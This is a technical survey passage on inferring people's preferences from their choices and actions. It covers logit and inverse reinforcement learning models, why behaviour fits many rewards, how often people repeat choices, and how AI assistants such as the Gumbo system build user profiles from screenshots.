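Such ranges still don't explain the disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50–50 split in anonymous choices fits three different populations. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may always want A and half always B, or nobody may have a preference but everyone has to pick. Personalization would help only the second population. Asking the same people again identifies it, because each person would repeat their choice even though two different people would disagree half the time. Letting people decline to choose identifies the third.

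Aiyer and Shao cite a proof that one comparison per person isn't enough to find the option with the highest average utility, however many people take part. They show that the number of times each person must repeat a comparison grows only slowly as the gap between the options shrinks, if b is known and the same for everyone.

### From single choices to sequences of actions

People often reach a result through several steps, and the steps only make sense together. Suppose a user wants a 120-word email. She can accept a 200-word draft and delete 80 words, or accept a 60-word draft and type another 60. She accepts the longer draft. A model that uses only her choice of draft would infer that she prefers longer emails.

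Inverse reinforcement learning estimates preferences from whole sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and finds behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method takes a record of behaviour and a description of the person's options at each point and what each would have led to. It returns a reward function under which the recorded behaviour earns a high total compared with the alternatives. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, as in a personal reward model, so the method estimates the weights.

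It usually assumes that people are noisily rational, which extends the logit model from options to paths:

P(path) = exp(b × total reward of the path) / (the sum of the same expression over all available paths).

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies this formula to people who pick a favourite from a short list, where each item may be a whole sequence. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person picks a path by acting, and the alternatives are all the other paths she could have taken. There may be too many to list, so practical methods approximate the sum.

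In the email example, both paths end in the same message. If deleting 80 words lowers the user's reward by 1 unit and typing 60 lowers it by 3, the path through the long draft is better by 2, and with b = 1 she takes it 88% of the time. In this model, a dislike of typing can explain her choice without any taste for long emails. Other reward functions would fit this one choice equally well, and only behaviour in other situations could rule some of them out.

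The noisily rational assumption is that people know what they can do, foresee the results, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. These can all be false for someone using unfamiliar software. If the assistant has a "shorten" button that the user has never noticed, she will keep deleting words by hand, and a model that includes the button among her options will tend to infer that she likes doing so.

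## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

In the example of the unnoticed "shorten" button, the model infers the wrong preference because it assumes the user knows the button exists. Any wrong assumption about what a person believes or how she decides can cause the same kind of error, and an observer with enough freedom to vary these assumptions can fit any preference to any behaviour.

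### Three explanations of one record

Daniel, another invented user, sells second-hand furniture online. His assistant drafts a description of each item, which he can publish as it is or edit first. He has published 200 drafts in a row without editing them.

| Explanation | What he prefers | What he believes | How he decides | Predicted record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He likes the drafts | The draft as it stands | Editing would add nothing | Reads and compares | Publishes all 200 |
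| He doesn't read them | A livelier description | The drafts are probably lively enough | Presses "publish" out of habit | Publishes all 200 |
| He thinks editing isn't worth the time | A livelier description | Editing takes ten minutes and sells nothing | Reads and compares | Publishes all 200 |

Let g be how much more Daniel would like an edited description than the draft, and let c be the effort he expects editing to take, on the same scale. Someone who weighs g against c will edit only when g is greater. If Daniel likes the drafts, g is 0 and he never edits. If he thinks editing isn't worth the time, g might be 3 and c might be 5, so he doesn't edit. If he doesn't read the drafts, g might be 3 and c only 1, but he doesn't edit because he never makes the comparison.

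His preference is therefore not identifiable from this record, meaning that the data fit more than one possible preference. A longer record reduces the uncertainty from slips and chance, but 2,000 acceptances would fit all three explanations as well as 200 do.

A developer who wants to improve the assistant needs to know which explanation is right. If Daniel likes the drafts, she should leave them alone. If he doesn't read them, she could highlight the claims he ought to check, and if he thinks editing takes too long, she could make it quicker. He may also overestimate how long editing takes. If the true figure is 2 rather than 5, he would be better off editing, and his 200 acceptances come from a mistake.

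### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in its most general form. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

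p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. The observer only has to work backwards from π to the planner p and the reward function R. But behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless.

Three of the resulting explanations are especially crude. Applied to Daniel, they are:

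- He wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and his planner makes him do what he does anyway.
- He wants exactly what he does. In each situation, the action he takes has a reward of 1 and every other action 0, and he always picks the highest.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does. The action he takes has a reward of −1 and every other action 0, and he always picks the lowest.

All three predict everything Daniel will ever do, including what he would do in experiments nobody has run.

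Explanations with opposite rewards can also both be believable. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have concluded that Bob probably has the weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both explanations predict that she calls.

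*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories always make the same predictions, either can be used to make them. But when two sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, the choice between them matters as soon as somebody acts on it. An assistant that plays Alice's next hand for her has to know whether to try to win it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if the observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

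### Why the simplest explanation can be the wrong one

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

Their argument begins with a lower limit on description length. Applying a planner to a reward that fits with it produces the policy, and this takes very little code. So no pair that fits can have a description much shorter than the policy's own. The three crude explanations come very close to this limit, because a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of them. For example, the program for "he wants exactly what he does" looks up Daniel's action and gives it a reward of 1.

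A sensible explanation has to contain more information, because it must separate what a person wants from her mistakes and specify how large those mistakes are. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their behaviour would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't show that these effects are errors. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture with supporting evidence, because a proof would require a formal definition of "sensible".

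Favouring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from one with the opposite preferences. If a planner p and a reward R fit a person's behaviour, then so does the reverse of R combined with a planner that reverses the reward it receives and then applies p. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the length of the program. An assistant that adopted the reversed explanation would predict Daniel's behaviour perfectly but work against his preferences in everything it did.

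The argument depends on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation has the shortest code. It holds for languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. Simplicity still fails to identify the true explanation if the measure of complexity includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three crude explanations but allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

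People use assumptions about what humans want and how badly they reason to reject the idea that Daniel hates everything he does, and those assumptions don't come from his record.

### What stays hidden when a person makes no mistakes

Even if the observer knows the planner, and the person always acts in the way that earns the most reward, some ambiguity remains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the first papers on the method. A reward of 0 everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and many other reward functions usually fit too. Ng and Russell suggested picking one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. That gives a single answer, but the choice is a rule of thumb.

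*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals little more than which actions are best. Noisily rational behaviour, of the kind the logit model describes, reveals more because the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. When people compare short sequences of actions, the noise in their choices allows unlimited data to determine nearly the whole reward function, provided the noise follows the assumed formula exactly.

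If the estimate will only guide decisions in the same environment, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless because all the candidate preferences lead to the same actions, but it can matter a great deal in a new environment. One source of this problem is how much a person discounts the future.

Suppose Daniel can answer a buyer immediately with a quick reply, or spend one step getting a draft and send a polished reply at the next step. He is in a hurry, so he counts anything one step away at half its value. Two reward functions, A and B, fit his behaviour:

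| Reward function | Sending a quick reply | Getting a draft | Sending the polished reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Under A, the polished route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under B, it is worth 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. The quick reply is worth 9 under both, so Daniel sends it, and he would even slip equally often under A and B. Then the assistant starts handling his messages overnight, when a delay does no harm and later rewards count in full. The polished route is now worth 10 under A but 8 under B, so the better choice is the polished reply under A and the quick one under B.

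B comes from A by a change called potential shaping:

R_B = R_A + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation).

Here γ is the weight on the next step (0.5 in the example), and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation (4 with an unsent draft and 0 otherwise). Potential shaping doesn't change which actions are best as long as γ stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that in all but trivial environments, reward functions that favour the same actions under one γ can favour different actions under another.

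Random outcomes also make preferences harder to infer. Suppose Daniel's "regenerate" button gives him a better draft half the time and a worse one half the time. How often he presses it depends only on the average reward. An average of 1 could mean that a better draft is worth 4 and a worse one −2, or that a better draft is worth −10 and a worse one 12. If an update makes the better draft appear nine times in ten, the average becomes 3.4 in the first case and −7.8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances differ between the old environment and the new one, the old data place no limit on the average reward in the new one. Their theorem applies only if the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the action. An analyst can avoid the problem by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, but that would mean Daniel values pressing the button equally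 whichever draft he gets.

### When the model of human error is wrong

Real observers don't know the planner, so they assume one, usually noisy rationality. But people depart from it in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead. She goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a distant one, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is at least nearly as good as the distant one. Across the paper's simulations, observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality inferred rewards far less accurately than observers who modelled the biases correctly.

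Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a bad result and a good one. The bad result applies when the person can choose among a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible true model of the person that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but for which the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof works by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

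The good result is that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a tighter guarantee. This requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their experiments with simulated biases, a small error in the model led to a small error in the inferred reward.

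They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to copy this behaviour, treated the copy as the true human model, and used its behaviour to infer where the pad was. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved their assumed model from near-perfect play towards the copy. This is encouraging, but the researchers had only one number to infer, and they could improve their assumed model by mixing in the true one, which a company that wants to know why Daniel accepts drafts doesn't have.

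*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in a model of human choice still allow a good enough estimate of the reward, meaning one that recommends the same optimal behaviour as the true reward. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no departure from it, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates many, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. Daniel fails this condition if he doesn't read the drafts, because editing would then be best for him and he never does it.

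In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error and find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. This is a much more pessimistic conclusion than that of Hong and colleagues. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two sets of reward parameters. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large distance without changing the recommended behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but recommend opposite behaviour. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

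Suppose a user prefers long answers but pays so little attention that she picks them only 51% of the time. If the short answer appears more often on the left, and she taps the left side slightly more, her share of long answers might fall to 49%. That drop of two percentage points would reverse her estimated preference in a logit model that ignores position. She may still strongly prefer long answers, since inattention can produce a near-even split even when a preference is strong.

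Hong and colleagues' good result may well hold when there are only a few known features and the bias is well understood. But it doesn't justify trusting the preferences a model infers just because the model predicts behaviour well. A model can be nearly right about behaviour and still be wrong about what the person wants.

### What the replies have to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. Every practical method relies on such assumptions.

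One method is to add known biases to the model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), estimating a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the immediate present too much weight. Suppose Daniel keeps setting reminders to improve his listings and then ignores them. A model without hyperbolic discounting could not easily explain the reminders, but one with it could infer that he wants livelier descriptions and keeps putting off the work. This assumes that the model includes his actual bias, and that putting off the work is a mistake rather than a sensible use of his afternoon. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that even a correct model of the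 bias leaves a version of the potential-shaping ambiguity.

Fitting preferences and errors together can improve predictions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on language models instructed to play personas with particular preferences. The joint model generally predicted new choices better than two models that took the intended preferences as given, one of which assumed optimal choice while the other allowed only for imprecise choice. But reversing the sign of both the preferences and the planner in the joint model would leave all its predictions unchanged.

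A developer can try to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a neural network that imitates planning. Their method could infer rewards better than one that assumed the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach also relies either on people being close to noisily rational or on training examples in which the reward is already known. In the second case, the observer has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks where the reward is unknown.

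An observer can assume that people who are new to a tool get better with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve and tries to infer what she is aiming for. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Daniel has done the same thing 200 times, so his record shows no improvement to learn from.

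A developer can also change Daniel's situation and see what he does. Two changes would separate the three explanations:

| Change | He likes the drafts | He doesn't read them | He thinks editing isn't worth the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A one-tap button makes the draft livelier | Ignores it | Ignores it | Uses it |
| The draft calls an oak table pine | Corrects it | Publishes it | Corrects it if the mistake could cost him enough |

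If a person acts optimally, observing her in enough different environments removes all the reward ambiguity that matters. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a version in which an assistant performs a series of tasks for someone, who demonstrates what she wanted whenever its behaviour surprises her. This approach assumes that preferences stay the same across tasks. For people who make mistakes, it also needs limits on the planner, because the three crude explanations fit every result of every experiment. Less absurd ambiguities can remain too. If Daniel publishes the listing that calls oak pine, we learn from the experiment that he doesn't check, but not whether he would consider that a mistake. He may care about accuracy and be careless, or he may care more about finishing early.

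People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond a liking for simplicity. Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions from human writing. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that when options differ in thousands of features at once, ordinary training on choices can settle on explanations that no person would find reasonable. In the same paper, language models asked to explain a choice in words reliably gave reasonable explanations suited to the subject. In economics, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing life preferences through LLMs*, investigate whether language models can reveal preferences about life outcomes that are hard to measure with surveys.

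Using a language model this way assumes that the person resembles the people whose explanations are in the training text, and that those explanations were right. Neither assumption is safe for someone unusual, or for someone from a culture that the text represents badly. If the developer asked a language model about Daniel, the answer might reasonably be that he is busy, and would not be that he hates everything he publishes. The model is therefore useful for ruling out absurd explanations and choosing the next experiment. To find out whether he is busy or just satisfied, the developer would still have to give him the one-tap button and see whether he uses it.

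## How often people repeat the same choice

If Daniel used the one-tap button once, the developer still wouldn't know whether he would use it on the same listing next week. People often answer the same question differently the second time, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their answers.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when someone puts the same question to her again. Suppose a user picks draft A over draft B with probability p each time she sees the pair, and her first answer doesn't affect her second. Her answers match if she picks A both times or B both times, so her agreement is

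p² + (1 − p)².

Suppose a person choosing between two drafts independently picks the same one with probability p each time, where p is at least one half. Even given the exact value of p, a predictor can do no better than guess that draft every time, which is right with probability p. With p = 0.8, two choices agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 80%. In general, if the agreement rate is a, the best possible accuracy is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. This is higher than the agreement rate because both answers in a retest contain noise, while a prediction doesn't have to.

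But 80% is the highest accuracy compatible with 68% agreement, and it assumes that p is the same for every pair of drafts. Suppose instead that the user has a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chooses effectively at random in the other 64%. Her agreement is still 68% (36% + 32%), but the best possible accuracy falls to 68%. Other mixtures give a maximum between 68% and 80%.

A predictor can exceed this ceiling if it has data on what differed between the two occasions. Marta might send the short draft between viewings and the long one at her desk. A retest would record these choices as a disagreement, but a tool with access to her location could predict both.

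Inconsistency similarly limits how well numerical ratings can be predicted. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) explains that the correlation between a measured score and the true score equals the square root of the measurement's reliability. If two rounds of a user's ratings correlate at 0.64, even a perfect estimate of her underlying opinions would correlate with her ratings at only 0.8.

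### Chatbot answers after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model had written one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

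With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which puts the highest possible ceiling between 69% and 88%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", but the formula assumes only two options.

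The paper's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%. But retest agreement of 73.9% allows accuracy of up to 85%, so the model may still have plenty of room to improve. If participants had firm preferences about some pairs and guessed on the rest, though, the model is already close to the limit. The retest is too small to show which is true.

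### Kidney patients over five sessions

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated their questions many more times. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognize.

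Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions, including 132 who completed all five. The results cover only the 404, who may have been more careful than the people who dropped out.

For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified the patient that a participant chose most often and counted how many of her answers differed. On average, between 6% and 20% did. If these figures were the true probability of choosing the less favored patient (1 − p), retest agreement would be 89% and 68%, respectively. They probably understate how inconsistent the choices were, because the "usual" answer is defined as whichever one turned out to be more common. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would differ from her own most common answer 34% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

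Participants repeated their choices more often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were divided between the two. They changed their answers more often on comparisons that were difficult for them personally, meaning that a Bradley-Terry model of their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. Participants who considered more facts or took longer to respond also changed their answers more often, though response time had a weaker effect. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because random errors in the logit model are also most common when two options have similar scores.

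A separate analysis gives better evidence that some people changed how they decided. The researchers fitted a model to each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation between the time gap and agreement was small (−0.12). Noise alone would make the predictions differ, but it wouldn't make them differ more as the time between sessions increased.

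Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 who were steadier on both measures relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. The 153 who were less steady on both kept using many facts and changed the weight they gave each one. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group. In three of four tests, the error rate for this group also rose with the number of questions since training. A language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it was less accurate than the individual models for both groups.

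The steadier participants may have relied on fewer facts because they were tired, or because they had worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to use their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Answers with no preference behind them

People can also answer a question without having any view on it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them about the same political issues at different times. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and sort raters' responses into four types:

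- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever she happens to notice, so it may change with the wording or the setting.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a rater who misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own tastes or values, although it may still be unsettled.

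In PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

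These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the analysis left out everyone who repeated their score. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement, since they called a response a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible reason to have a preference about it. Unsurprisingly, they put all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk in that category. But the rater who gave the greeting a 10 may have been comparing it with a better answer she had just read.

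People can be very consistent about familiar things. In *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a majority of participants answered two questions about snacks the same way all ten times. Some consistently ranked fruit snacks above M&M's, while others consistently ranked them in reverse.

### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

The idea of constructed preferences draws on experiments in which people's answers changed with the way they were asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to compare two gambles, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott found the same pattern in 1979. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preference between such gambles and construct one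 to suit the task.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that people with stable preferences can also seem to reverse them. Suppose someone slightly prefers the safer of two gambles and chooses it 80% of the time. If she finds pricing the gambles harder than choosing between them, she may put a higher price on the safer one only 60% of the time. Both figures are above half, so both fit the same preference, but her choices and prices will often disagree.

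Researchers re-examined 323 earlier experiments on preference reversals. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. They then applied a more sensitive test to 84 newer datasets in which the same people had both chosen and priced gambles. Assuming that noise and preferences follow bell curves, this test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. But choices were more cautious than prices, which is the classic pattern, in only about half of the datasets, and less cautious in the rest. Preference reversals therefore can't be dismissed as noise, but the classic pattern is less general than the early experiments suggested.

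Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported the experiment with social security numbers in 2003. Students first said whether they would buy products such as wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard at a price equal to the last two digits of their number. They then named the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better of two wines, so the arbitrary number affected their prices much more than their rankings. Oscar Bergman and colleagues reproduced the effect on prices in 2010, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects in 2012.

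People may also fail to notice when someone changes their answer, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made. In later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers.

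Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when the chatbot answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people compared pairs of answers online. Four times each, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

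People who didn't notice that their chosen answer had been swapped may still have had a preference. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember which one they had chosen. Some didn't report the swap but gave reasons that matched their original choice. Wu also cites experiments in which a swap changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. In those experiments, the procedure for measuring a preference changed it, and an AI tool's suggestions may do the same.

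### Telling noise from a change of mind

Noise, a change of mind and the absence of any preference can all produce the same rate of agreement when people repeat a choice. If a user judges many pairs of drafts, five times each in one sitting and five times each in another, and her answers from the two sittings agree 68% of the time, any of the three could explain that rate.

| Explanation | Agreement within a sitting | Pairs with ten identical answers | Best possible accuracy |
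| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise: she picks her favourite 80% of the time | 68% | 11% | 80% |
| No preference about 64% of pairs, firm preferences about the rest | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| Change of mind about 32% of pairs, with no noise | 100% | 68% | 68% from her old answers, 100% from her new ones |

Repeating questions within a sitting can reveal a change of mind between sittings, provided people don't remember their earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues repeated comparisons both within and between sessions, but their main measure of stability combines all the answers. The order of answers also helps distinguish a change of mind from noise. If one answer in three sittings differs from the other two, it will be the middle one a third of the time when the cause is noise, but never when the cause is a single lasting change of mind. Distinguishing noise from a lack of preference takes many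 repetitions or an option to decline to choose.

A developer has to vary the wording or layout to detect constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues did this using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. On three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. But some of these differences could be ordinary noise, since there were no repeated scores for the same wording to compare them with.

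Developers can misread even consistent ratings. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may make the same choice every time, while the developer thinks she is judging whether the answer is practical. Someone would have to ask her what she meant. Asking would also help to explain a lasting change in her choices, which could come from reflection, fatigue or the tool's influence. These recent retests covered at most two weeks, so they provide little evidence about slower changes, such as those a two-year follow-up of PRISM participants could detect.

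For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That would be enough to identify most people who answer at random, but not to measure how predictable a particular user is. If 14 of 20 repeated answers match, the ceiling on that user's predictability could be from about 50% to 95%.

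## How AI assistants build profiles from conversations and computer use

Most AI assistants build a profile of a user from whatever she happens to type or do. A language model reads a record of this activity, such as a request or a screenshot, and writes a sentence like "User prefers brevity". The assistant saves the sentence and adds it to later prompts.

Unlike a personal reward model, a profile written this way is usually not based on an explicit choice model. The language model relies instead on unstated assumptions from its training text.

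### From a screenshot to a stored statement

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that builds a profile of a person from anything on their screen. When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images describes what was on the screen and what the user did. The system then applies a filter meant to keep out anything the user wouldn't expect it to save. For example, the filter should let through a work email about a conference but block a bank password.

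Next, a language model explains what the observation might show and writes a statement about the user. In one example, screenshots show the paper's first author switching between his draft and a video of an ice cream recipe. The model's explanation is that he appears distracted, and it writes that he "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing".

The model also rates its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets 1.0. "User needs to buy or rent a suit" takes more guesswork and gets 0.4. The model writes this number as text, like the statement itself. Shaikh and colleagues preferred this to using the model's word probabilities, which are often overconfident.

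The system stores the statement with its confidence, the explanation, the observations behind it and a decay score for how quickly it goes out of date. When an application later needs to know something about the user, a search scores each stored statement by how well its words match the query and multiplies that score by

exp(−2 × decay × age in days).

A statement keeps about a quarter of its score after a week with a decay of 0.1, but only 30% after a day with a decay of 0.6. The search also avoids returning near-duplicate statements.

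Each new statement goes through this search too. If a similar one is already in the profile, the language model rewrites them together. In the paper's example, the old statement said the user viewed recipes while writing, and the new one said the user had messaged recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model combined them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10 and a lower decay score than either. This turned two incidents into a near-permanent fact about the user, even though the colleague may have asked for the recipes and the video may have been a planned break.

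Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, which uses the profile to make suggestions nobody asked for. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is useful, B the benefit if it is, C the cost of a useless interruption, and M the cost of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. Interrupting is worthwhile if pB − (1 − p)C is greater than −pM, or equivalently if

p > C / (B + C + M).

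With B = 5, C = 4 and M = 1, Gumbo should interrupt if the chance is above 40%. The language model estimates B, C, M and the chance from the profile, so an overconfident profile would lead to too many interruptions.

### How often the statements were right

Eighteen people each ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements, chosen to cover a range of confidence levels. On average, they rated 76% as right, including every statement with the highest confidence. In a second study, five people let Gumbo record their screens for five days and judged 79% of the sampled statements right.

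Shaikh and colleagues also tested calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, its statements with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. They used the Brier score, which is the average of

(confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screens, and the paper describes both as calibrated, with errors mostly from too little confidence.

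These scores are less impressive when compared with giving every statement the same confidence. A confidence of 76% for every email statement would have scored 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18. For screens, a confidence of 50% for every statement would have scored 0.25, which is lower, and therefore better, than the actual 0.28. Low confidence is the safer mistake for an assistant that acts unprompted, and the system may still have ranked the likelier statements higher, even though its confidence values in the screen study were unreliable as literal probabilities.

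Searching and rewriting the profile hardly affected accuracy. A version that did neither, and wrote its statements from single emails, was right 74% of the time. The full system was much better calibrated than a version that rewrote statements without searching, which had a Brier score of 0.36. Participants also preferred the full system's statements in 62% of comparisons.

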